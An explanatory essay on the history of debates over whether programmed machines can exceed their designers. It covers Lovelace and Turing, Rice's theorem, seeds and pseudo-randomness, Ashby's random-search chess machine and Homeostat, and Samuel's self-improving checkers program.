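# Whether programmed machines fully determine their behaviour and whether intelligence needs stochastic search

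## What is being asked, and how Lovelace and Turing answered

Arguments over whether a programmed machine can do more than its programmers put into it go back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

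Her remark became one of the best-known objections to the idea that machines can think. It also bears on narrower questions that people have since asked about chess programs, learning systems and AI agents: whether they can behave in ways their makers neither foresaw nor controlled, whether they need some randomness to act intelligently, and how much of the credit for their results belongs to the people who built them.

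Lovelace wanted to temper exaggerated hopes for the engine. In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a mathematical truth. But she knew that people who order a calculation often cannot predict the result. In Note F, she cites about 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion that several astronomers had calculated. Fourteen differed in sign between calculations, and only 101 agreed exactly. She also grants in that note that one could invent mathematical laws at will, set the engine to work on them and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from this.

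Lovelace's worked example in Note G computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each term depends on the earlier ones. Twenty-five instruction cards are enough to compute any number of terms. At set points the engine checks whether a subtraction has reached zero, which determines whether it continues with the current number or starts on the next. The cards determine every value in the endless sequence, though the person who prepares the cards need not know any of the values beforehand.

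### Determined, foreseen, controlled

Lovelace's sentence can be read as several claims, and one can be true while another is false. Behaviour is *determined* when the program, its inputs and its starting state fix it, so that an exact rerun gives the same result. It is *foreseen* when the people who built the system know it in advance. It is *controlled* when people can prevent, stop or change it in time to matter.

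A simple arithmetic rule shows the difference between the first two. The rule halves an even number, or triples an odd one and adds 1, and is repeated until the number is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps and never rises above 40. From 28 it takes 18 steps and peaks at 52. From 27 it takes 111 steps and peaks at 9,232. The rule determines every step, yet a programmer who wrote it and tried only 26 and 28 would have no reason to expect the result for 27. Nobody has proved that the rule reaches 1 from every starting number. This claim, the Collatz conjecture, has been open since 1937, though computers have confirmed it for all starting numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹.

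Controlling a machine is also different from predicting what it will do. A person watching the run from 27 can halt it at step 50 without having foreseen anything. Someone who has worked out all 111 steps on paper has no control over a copy that runs on a machine out of reach. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later argued that machines may act faster than people can judge what the machines are doing.

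### What no general method can decide

For many programs, a good enough analyst can tell what the program will do from its text alone, so the programmer surprised by 27 may just have been lazy. But no single method works for all programs, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

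The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a method could always decide this. One could then write a program that applies the method to its own code, runs forever if the method predicts that it will finish, and stops if the method predicts that it will not. The method would be wrong about that program, so no such method exists.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows how Rice's theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. The property might be, for instance, "answers every number with its square". Given a program A and an input w for which nobody knows whether A finishes, one can write a new program that takes a number, runs A on w, discards the result and, if that run ends, returns the square of the number. The new program has the squaring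 property exactly when A finishes on w, so a reliable test for squaring would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem is easy to overstate. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers regularly prove things about particular programs. It concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Anyone can still run a program on a given input and see what happens, as with 27. But because its proof does not involve chance, the theorem does show that foresight can be limited even when everything is determined.

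### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the claim that machines could think. He did not dispute that computers are determined. He classed them as "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another, and gave the example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a lever holds it. A small table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting. Anyone with the table and the starting position can predict everything the wheel will do. The same holds in principle for a computer, but the one then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, so predicting its behaviour would in practice take another computer.

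Turing first followed the physicist Douglas Hartree in reading Lovelace as saying only that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think the Analytical Engine could originate anything, which does not prove that it could not. The engine was also a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other discrete-state machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

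He then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he calculated hastily or not at all, and that his guesses were often wrong. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. The run from 27 illustrates how someone can know a fact without seeing everything that follows from it.

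Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program of his on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He aimed this challenge at the argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules describes their conduct, though writers sometimes count it among his answers to Lovelace. He was showing that a failure to find the rules by observation does not prove that there are none. Turing had the instructions and could have worked out any reply by hand with enough patience. The example therefore shows how little someone who sees only the replies may foresee, but it does not show that the programmer is limited in the same way.

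At the end of the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace and compared a machine to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. An idea put into a machine may be like a neutron entering a pile below critical size, which causes a disturbance that dies away. Above critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. The outcome depends on how many further ideas each idea prompts on average. An average of one half gives two ideas in total, counting the first, and nine tenths gives ten. At one or more, the expected total has no limit. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical. He did not claim to know, and he classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief". Even a supercritical machine could be fully determined, so the comparison concerns how much can follow from what the programmer puts in.

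Turing's more substantial proposal was the learning machine. He suggested writing a simple program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one for an adult mind. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he called his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He noted that the amount of information conveyed by rewards and punishments cannot exceed their number, so he wanted other channels of instruction as well. A teacher who only rewards and punishes judges the machine's results and leaves most of its internal arrangements unspecified.

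A machine can learn by changing lesser rules while its basic rules stay fixed. This may seem contradictory, but Turing compared the basic rules to the Constitution of the United States, under which lesser laws come and go. In current terms, the program stays fixed and adjusts its *parameters*, stored numbers that influence its behaviour. If nothing random enters from outside, the outcome is still determined, because the same program, starting numbers and lessons in the same order produce the same parameters. But Turing wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In an ordinary computation, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, though he conceded in a footnote that Lovelace had not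 used the word "only".

### Whether surprise is enough

Turing expected his critics to say that such surprises came from his own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that this changed the subject from surprise to consciousness, and that finding a person or a book surprising takes as much of a mental act. His answer does not address the critics' valid point that a surprise, such as one caused by a mistaken guess about a voltage, can reflect the guesser's error. Nobody would say that the halving and tripling rule originated the number 9,232 because a reader had not expected it.

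According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued in 2001 that computers surprise us because we are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware fails, and that none of this amounts to origination. The entry's reply is that people originate something whenever they produce a new sentence that fits the conversation, and that the critics have not shown that a computer cannot do the same. The critics' paper, *Creativity the Turing Test and the Better Lovelace Test*, proposes a stricter test, which a machine passes only if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. This excludes surprises that come from mere carelessness. But the verdict can change without any change in the machine, since a designer who cannot explain the output now may be able to later.

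Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that Turing replaced a question about originating with one about surprising, and that the two coincide only occasionally. A pupil who has mastered long division can work alone within given rules, but originating something, on her account, means questioning and changing inherited conventions while remaining intelligible to the people who share them. This is a stricter requirement for a machine than behaving in unforeseen ways.

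The philosopher Darren Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, thinks that Turing's answer to Lovelace rests mainly on his discussion of learning machines. Some readers had connected that discussion with a different objection, drawn from mathematical logic. Abramson restated his case in *Descartes' influence on Turing* (2011), where he credits Turing with the view that a computer can think only if it is unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Being unpredictable only to people who don't know the program is not enough. Abramson imagines a composer who builds her own finished symphonies into a program and then dies without telling anyone. The audience can't predict the music, but nobody who knew the facts would call the computer its originator.

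Abramson quotes texts by Turing from 1951 that support him. In them, Turing wrote that if a program led a machine to do something interesting "which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He also called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's lessons so that they automatically built up a structure the teacher had intended from the start. A learning machine can therefore fail the condition if its education is only an indirect way of building in a known result.

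However, the condition needs careful wording. Abramson supports it with Turing's 1936 proof that some computers can't be predicted even by people who know how they work. That proof concerns what a machine will do over unlimited time. Anyone who can run an identical copy of a particular machine from the same state, with the same inputs, can find out what it will do in the next hour. Turing himself allowed that the teacher could still predict the pupil to some extent. Abramson's argument is stronger when it concerns understanding. A printout of a computer's complete internal state shows everything stored in it and where, yet a programmer can study it for days without seeing why the program misbehaves. In that sense, a builder can have a complete description of the mechanism and still not foresee what it will do.

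### Random numbers, seeds and repeatability

Randomness seems to be a more direct way to make a machine behave in ways its program does not determine, and Turing thought it was probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine. Whether the program still fully determines the machine's behaviour depends on where the random numbers come from.

Most programs that use "random" numbers compute them. *Pseudo-random numbers* look irregular, but a fixed rule produces them from a starting value called the *seed*. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, returning to 7 after sixteen steps. Practical generators use far larger numbers and better rules, so the repetition comes too late to matter.

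*Physical randomness* comes from a process outside the computation, such as radioactive decay. Turing described a computer with an instruction to throw a die, or use an electronic equivalent, and store the result. He added that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of π, which are fixed.

A program with a recorded seed is as repeatable as one that uses no random numbers. The generator is part of the program, and the seed is another input. Together they determine in advance every number the generator produces. Running the same program with the same data and seed therefore produces the same choices and the same result, provided that nothing else differs between the runs, such as the order in which parallel parts of the computation finish. Changing the seed may change the result, as changing any other input may.

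A run that uses a pseudorandom generator is still determined if nobody records the seed, but nobody can repeat it on purpose. If the random numbers come from a physical source, the program and its ordinary inputs no longer fix the outcome, and a second run may go differently however carefully the operator restores the starting state. Logging the numbers makes even that run repeatable, because the machine can read them from the log instead of drawing new ones.

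## Ashby's chess machine and the case for a random source

Turing thought a random element would be useful in a learning machine. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied how brains adapt, went further in 1952 and claimed that a machine needs a random source to play chess with better judgment than its designer. Asaro's *Bibliography* of Ashby's work (1999) lists two versions of this claim from that year, a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* and a talk at the ninth Macy conference. At the Macy conferences, mathematicians, engineers and brain researchers discussed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

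Ashby excluded machines that win by looking further ahead than their designers. If the designer can examine three moves ahead, the machine may examine only three. Programmers call this examination of possible moves and replies *look-ahead search*. The search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the player must judge which side stands better in the last position examined. A program makes that judgment with an *evaluation function*, a formula or network that gives the position a score. A machine with the same look-ahead as its designer can therefore outplay him only if its evaluation function is better than any he knows how to write.

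### From the brilliant move to the Geiger counter

Suppose a mediocre chess player programs a machine with his own rules for judging moves. A brilliant move often looks bad by these rules, for instance because it sacrifices the queen for an attack whose strength appears only later. A machine that follows the rules will always reject that move. A player who chooses legal moves at random will usually play terribly but can make the brilliant move, because no rule excludes it. Ashby concluded that moves better than the designer's must come from a random source.

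Being able to make a brilliant move is of little use to a machine unless it also has some way of keeping what works. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random player finds the one brilliant move one time in 30. If a win takes ten such moves in a row, the chance of finding them all is one in 30^10, or about one in 590 trillion.

In Ashby's design, a Geiger counter, which registers particles from radioactive decay, would supply the machine with random numbers. The machine would use these to form random transformations of the position and random valuations to go with them. It would keep the combinations it had used if it won and break them up if it lost. This is an early description of *stochastic search*, a method of trying candidates chosen partly at random and keeping those that score well. The designer has to know the rules of chess and how to tell a win from a loss, but not what good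 judgment consists of.

However, the result of a game provides at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If only one set of valuations in a million outplays the designer, the machine would need about 20 games to find it even if each game ruled out half of the remaining sets. Testing the sets one at a time could take hundreds of thousands of games. Each set would also need more than one game, because a poor set can win by luck.

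Ashby's argument also has a gap. The designer's rules keep the brilliant move out, but a machine can do without those rules and still be fully determined. It could go through every legal move, or a long list of evaluation functions, in a fixed order and reach the same candidates as the Geiger counter. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM in the 1950s, improved with practice without using random numbers. The argument does support the weaker claim that the machine needs candidates from outside the designer's preferences and a way to test them that does not depend on his judgment.

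### Bigelow, Wiesner and Ashby's reply

Two engineers at the conference challenged the random source. Julian Bigelow said the noise added no information. Jerome Wiesner compared the machine's task to finding a card in a deck, and said that a systematic search finds the card as fast on average as going through a shuffled deck.

Bigelow was right if he meant information about chess. Nobody can predict the clicks of a Geiger counter, but they are unrelated to which moves win, so listening to them would not improve a player's game. Ashby later took a similar position in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), where he wrote that people and computers alike can select better than chance only because of "information received and processed". In the chess machine, that information comes from the results of games, and the counter only supplies candidates for the games to test.

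In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby answered the related objection that all the variation in the machine's trials comes from the designer, who built the part that produces them. He replied that the designer can connect that part to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube. The tube disturbs the machine until it reaches a solution, and then the machine blocks the noise. The designer has supplied the test and the connection, but not the individual trials.

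This reply gives a reason not to attribute each candidate to the designer, but no reason to expect a noisy tube to find a good candidate sooner than a systematic list would. The editorial introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's reprinted papers, draws a different conclusion from the chess paper. It describes the true designer as both the machine's builder and the environment that sends the machine information. On that account, a machine can show more design than its builder put in because it learns from experience, whether or not it uses random numbers.

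### How many trials a search takes

Wiesner's claim can be tested with a calculation. Suppose that K of N candidates are solutions, placed at random. The solutions divide the N − K failures into K + 1 stretches, including those before the first solution and after the last, with an average length of (N − K)/(K + 1). A searcher who never repeats a candidate goes through one stretch of failures before reaching a solution, so the search takes (N + 1)/(K + 1) trials on average.

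The order of the search does not affect this result. Finding one card in a shuffled deck of 52 takes 53/2, or 26.5, trials on average, whether the searcher starts at the top, starts at the bottom or draws at random without putting cards back. A searcher who puts each card back before drawing again needs N/K, or 52, trials on average.

Turing had compared the two kinds of search in 1950. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 works, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st trial. Random draws from the 149 numbers between 51 and 199 take an average of 75 trials without repeats and 149 with them. The systematic method does better in this example because 81 happens to lie near the start of the range.

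Turing noted that random search does not require keeping track of the numbers already tried. The same number may be tried twice, but this matters little when there are several solutions. Systematic search may have to get through an "enormous block" of failures first. He thought that learning, seen as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher, probably had very many solutions, so random search seemed better. He also noted that evolution uses random search, since it has no way of recording which genetic combinations have already been tried.

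In a third case, which shows the block he was worried about, only the last hundred of 1,000 numbered candidates, from 901 to 1,000, are solutions. Counting up from 1 takes 901 trials to find a solution, while random draws take about 10 on average, with or without repeats.

| Search | Counting up or top to bottom | Random, no repeats (average) | Random, with repeats (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
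| One card in a shuffled deck of 52 | 26.5 on average | 26.5 | 52 |
| Turing's number, 81, among 51 to 199 | 31 | 75 | 149 |
| Solutions 901 to 1,000 among 1,000 | 901 | 9.9 | 10 |

A search can overcome a bad starting point without randomness. Counting down from 1,000 succeeds on the first trial. Trying every hundredth number, starting with 1, 101 and 201, reaches 901 on the tenth trial. This regular order is about as fast as random draws because it spreads the early trials across the whole range.

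An irregular order offers some protection when the searcher does not know where the solutions lie. For every fixed order, some arrangement puts all the solutions last, and the search then takes 901 trials here. If the searcher draws the order at random after the solutions are in place, the search takes about 10 trials on average, however the solutions are arranged. Wiesner's argument holds for a deck that someone has already shuffled. Turing's warning applies when solutions cluster and a systematic search might reach the cluster last.

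Random choice can also substitute for memory, as Turing's remark about keeping track suggests. *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) gives an example from control engineering, in which a simple machine that makes random choices can solve a regulation problem that no deterministic finite-state machine can solve.

None of these savings in trials requires physical randomness. A pseudo-random order spreads the trials just as well, provided that the positions of the solutions are unrelated to how the generator works. An opponent who knows the seed could place the solutions where the search will reach them last, so the seed must be kept secret from such an opponent. Later proofs show when unpredictable choice gives an advantage.

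Knowing something about the problem can save far more trials than changing the order of the search. Only seven numbers between 50 and 200 are perfect squares, and Turing's number has to be one of them. A searcher who notices this tries 64, then 81, and finishes in two trials. Ashby gives a similar example in the 1956 paper, with 40 black squares scattered over a board. The reprint gives the total number of squares as "114", but it must be 144. A random search finds a black square in about 3.6 trials on average, or about 2.4 if the searcher knows that the black squares lie in certain quarters of the board.

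### Amplifying selection

By 1956 Ashby had extended his argument from chess to problem-solving in general. He treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and asked whether a machine could select more powerfully than the person who built it. He drew an analogy with physical work. One stoker can keep a factory running because the coal he shovels releases much more energy than he spends, though Ashby supposed that medieval engineers must often have argued that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. He wanted a designer's small act of selection to set off a larger one in the same way, as when a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil.

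His numerical example is a telephone call. A man who knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides on Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a choice of 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. Both selected the same plumber, but the man's one-bit choice led to a 15.6-bit choice because the directory is a much larger set.

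The extra 14.6 bits have a source, just as the stoker's extra energy does. The man had learned of two plumbers before he chose one, and the directory's compilers had already matched each name to a number. Without the name or the directory, the secretary could only dial at random. Ashby's amplifier therefore fits Bigelow's remark about noise quite well. It brings in information that the designer does not have, but that information has to exist somewhere or come from tests.

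Ashby hoped to apply the method to society. The designer might ask for an economy that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. These conditions are easy to write down, even if nobody knows which arrangement would satisfy them. The designer would build a machine that can come to rest only when the conditions hold, and connect it to the economy or, preferably, to a faster model of it. Until the conditions hold, the machine keeps changing the arrangement. Ashby compared this to a power of veto, because either part can keep the whole system from settling.

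He proved that if such a system settles, it settles on a solution. The theorem does not show that the system will settle, or how soon. The machine also would not correct a badly chosen condition, because it tests only the conditions the designer gave it.

### The Homeostat

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet whose movements affected the other three. The goal was to keep all four magnets steady near the centre. If a magnet swung too far, a switch moved to its next position and changed the connections, and this repeated until the magnets settled. Each unit's switch had 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations, though the figure in the 1956 paper is about 300,000.

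Ashby took the values for these switch positions from a printed table of random numbers. Once he had wired them in, chance played no further part in the design, because the positions of the magnets and switches determined which setting the machine would try next. But he had not foreseen which combinations would restore stability.

In one test, Ashby added a complication he had thought of only after building the Homeostat. He joined two of its magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches stepped through settings until one made it stable again. When Ashby removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place. The machine had adjusted to a condition Ashby had not planned for, using values he had put into it.

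Turing had told Ashby beforehand that a general-purpose computer could do this kind of thing. In a 1946 letter quoted in *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018), Turing wrote that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". He meant the ACE, an early digital machine that he was working on. According to ashby.info, Turing advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE, but Ashby built the Homeostat instead. A catalogue entry on Archives Hub describes a later letter in which Ashby told Turing that the machine was finished and that he thought the ACE could imitate it.

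Greif describes Ashby's scheme as random variation followed by deterministic selection, on the model of Darwinian evolution. The Homeostat shows that the variation can come from a fixed list, as long as the list is long and varied enough to contain a setting that works. If no setting on the list works, the switches step through all the combinations without success. Ashby wanted a live source of noise partly because it can keep producing new values, though a pseudo-random generator with a long enough sequence would also work.

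### Why generating answers is cheap

Ashby argued that producing new ideas is easy and rejecting the bad ones is hard, so he thought people admired genius for the wrong thing. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, so about 73 binary digits are enough to specify one.

A child who doodles for long enough will write the equation, and in a sense the air writes it too. Ashby treated each molecule's turns to the left or right after collisions as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. This does not help a mathematician, because the molecules produce false equations just as readily and nothing distinguishes the true one from the rest.

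Finding the equation by blind search would take far longer than the air takes to produce it. There are 2⁷³, or about 9.4 × 10²¹, possible strings. A machine testing a million strings a second would need about 300 million years to try them all, and would find the equation after about 150 million years on average. Drawing strings at random, with repeats allowed, would raise the average to about 300 million years, even if the randomness came from a physical source.

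Better feedback would shorten the search. If the test showed which symbols were right, the machine could find each of the 13 separately, in at most 13 × 50 = 650 trials, or less than a thousandth of a second. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining strings, about 73 answers would be enough. Ashby called the symbol-by-symbol method selection by components and thought it perhaps the most powerful way to shorten a search. In his own example, with 1,000 components and 100 possibilities for each, finding the right possibility for each component separately takes a little over a day at one trial a second, while no conceivable machine could test all the combinations.

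Most problems fall between these extremes, because a test gives more information than whether a candidate is wrong but does not check every part separately. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, also generates candidates and selects among them by score, but its search is not blind because language models generate the candidate programs.

In the same paper, Ashby overestimated the size of a chess search because he miscounted the possible moves. He gave each side ten men with six possible moves each and counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at every turn. He calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. But only one man moves in a turn, so each turn offers 60 possible moves. Four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the same machine could examine in 13 seconds. Exhaustive look-ahead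 over a few moves was therefore much more practical than Ashby's figure suggests, though each further turn multiplies the work by 60.

Ashby also came to doubt that chess was a good test of a mechanical brain. A search goes faster when a small change to a candidate changes its score only slightly, because the searcher can keep a good candidate and vary it a little. He thought this was common in nature, and stockbreeders rely on it. In chess, moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. But those jumps are in the value of board positions. A small change to a program's evaluation function may alter only a few of its moves, so the program could still improve its judgment gradually.

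## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM who studied machine learning in his spare time, wrote a checkers program that improved gradually through many small changes to its evaluation function. In 1959 he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. A year later Norbert Wiener cited IBM's checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Samuel replied that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

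Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. The game was still far too large to search completely. He estimated that exploring every path would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore relied on limited look-ahead and an evaluation function. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved, without examining every path, that perfect play leads to a draw.

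### How the program chose a move

The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It followed some lines further, up to a limit of 20, mainly when a capture was pending. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines with its evaluation function.

The program could not head straight for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would try to prevent it. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +7 and −5 to the machine, while move B offers a choice between +3 and +4. A sensible opponent answers A with the −5 position and B with the +3 position, so the machine should play B. The program works back from the end of each line of play, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own. This rule is called *minimax*, and the number that reaches the current position is its *backed-up score*.

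The evaluation function was a weighted sum. Its main component was piece advantage, which weighted kings and ordinary pieces three to two. Samuel fixed this component, and the program could not alter it. He pointed out that with its sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. The other components, which he called terms, measured features such as mobility and control of the centre.

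### Learning by memory and by adjusting weights

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In one, rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores. If a three-move search ended in a stored position whose score came from looking three moves ahead, the resulting score reflected six moves of lookahead. The program stored that score too, so the scores from later searches could reflect even more.

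Stored wins caused an unexpected problem in endgames such as two kings against one. Nearly every move there leads to a winning position, so the program had no basis for choosing the quickest win and could play on indefinitely. Samuel solved this by reducing each score slightly for every move it was passed back. The program then chose quicker wins when it was ahead and slower losses when it was behind.

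With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that improving it significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated this version a better-than-average novice.

The second method, which Samuel called generalisation, changed the evaluation function. He supplied 38 terms in addition to piece advantage. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It had to determine how much each term mattered and whether a high value was good or bad. Its only measure of a position was the formula it was meant to improve.

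Samuel's solution relied on look-ahead, because a score backed up from several moves ahead is usually a better guide than a direct estimate, even if both use the same flawed formula. The program saved its score for a position and, at its next turn, compared it with the backed-up score of the new position. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If the saved score was 10 and the later one 18, delta was +8, which suggested that the first estimate had been too low. The terms that had counted in the machine's favour should then get more weight, and those that had counted against it less. If the later score was 4, delta was −6 and the correction went the other way.

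To make these corrections, the program kept a running average for each term. The average rose towards +1 when the term's sign agreed with delta's and fell towards −1 when it did not. For example, when the program averaged over 16 moves, an agreement raised an average of 0.20 by a sixteenth of its distance to 1, to 0.25. The program gave the largest weight to the term with the highest average and weighted the others in proportion, rounding their weights to powers of 2. If a term's average became negative, the program reversed the term's sign in the formula.

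Agreement between earlier and later scores is not enough. Samuel noted that a program could achieve it by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with who is winning. The fixed piece advantage prevented this by tying the scores to captures. The backgammon program TD-Gammon later built on the same idea of correcting an estimate with a later one.

### Alpha and Beta

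Samuel had little success when the program adjusted its formula while playing both sides. He then divided the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula throughout a game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark.

After three black marks, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero, a change Samuel called "fairly drastic and arbitrary". A learner that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at settings that any small change would make worse, even when much better settings exist. Removing the leading term moved Alpha away from such settings so that it could start improving from somewhere else.

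The program also replaced terms that seemed unimportant. After each move, it put a mark against the term with the lowest average. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

### Erratic learning and misassigned credit

Samuel started the first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Alpha won 16 games against Beta and lost 12.

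| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term | Quality of play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | Approaching a "better-than-average player" |

These results do not measure how strong the program was against people. Alpha lost most of its last seven games just as its play was becoming respectable, because its opponent already had Alpha's earlier improvements. Learning was unstable, as at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

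Samuel traced part of the instability to what researchers now call *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which earlier choices caused a later result. (This is separate from whether a person or a machine deserves credit for a win.) The program ignored any delta below a minimum to avoid reacting to trivial differences. As a result, it credited positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the earlier positions that had prepared for them.

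Suppose the program scores four successive positions at 10, 12, 14 and 30, and ignores differences below 5. It ignores the first two changes, but the jump from 14 to 30 makes it correct its weights according to the terms in the position just before the jump. It gives no credit to the quiet moves that made the jump possible.

In the revised version, the program kept the first position as its reference until the difference became large enough. It would compare 12, 14 and 30 with the original 10, and correct its weights according to the terms in that first position. This could cause the opposite mistake of crediting a position that came too early. Samuel accepted the risk because he knew of no precise way to assign credit.

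He also found that bad play by the opponent often misled the program, because it credited its own terms when a blunder improved its score. He therefore made the corrections for a positive delta less drastic. He also had the program replace a term every 32 moves instead of every eight, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its formula, so that a single lucky win would not be enough.

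In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel thought the fewer losses and many draws showed more stable learning, but he warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta now received Alpha's formula less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the transfer during some of the tests. He also stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and judged them by the final position.

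The program that adjusted its weights became good at the middle game, where rote learning had helped least, but its openings remained weak. After 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

### Improvement without random draws

Samuel's published learning rule contains many arbitrary choices, such as the thresholds of three black marks and eight tallies, but no random draws. To vary the games, he had Beta open with each of seven moves in a fixed cycle. He wrote that terms enter and leave the formula at "random times", but the tallies determined those times. With the same starting weights, settings and moves from any human opponents, a rerun would produce the same formula.

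The first series is therefore evidence against the claim that a machine needs chance to improve its judgment. The rules for look-ahead stayed the same while the weights and the choice of terms changed, and play improved from extremely poor to approaching better than average. The variation, which Ashby had wanted a Geiger counter to provide, came from the reserve list, the forced openings and the occasional removal of a leading term, and the program then tested the results in games.

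However, Samuel's results do not fully refute Ashby. Ashby was concerned with machines that surpass their designer's judgment without looking further ahead, but Samuel's program followed some lines for up to 20 moves. Samuel did not publish a match against his program that separated the effect of better judgment from that of longer look-ahead. He also did not compare his method with one that used random changes, which might have freed Alpha from local maxima just as well or better.

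### How strong the program was

Outplaying Samuel was a modest achievement because, by his own later account, he was not a very good checkers player. In 1962 the program won a game against a much stronger opponent, Robert Nealey. The AI researchers McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) recall in *Arthur Samuel* that Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked Samuel for the program's best game to include in their anthology *Computers and Thought*. Samuel took the request as an opportunity to challenge the Connecticut state champion, who by their account was fourth in the national rankings. The program won, and the champion wrote the commentary for the book.

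One win shows the program could beat a strong player, but not that it would do so regularly. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail and drew a fifth, played hurriedly over the board. The Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, later beat newer versions twice. Samuel reported these results in 1967 and acknowledged that the program still could not outplay the best humans. McCarthy and Feigenbaum write that the program continued to improve at Stanford until other programs outclassed it in the 1970s.

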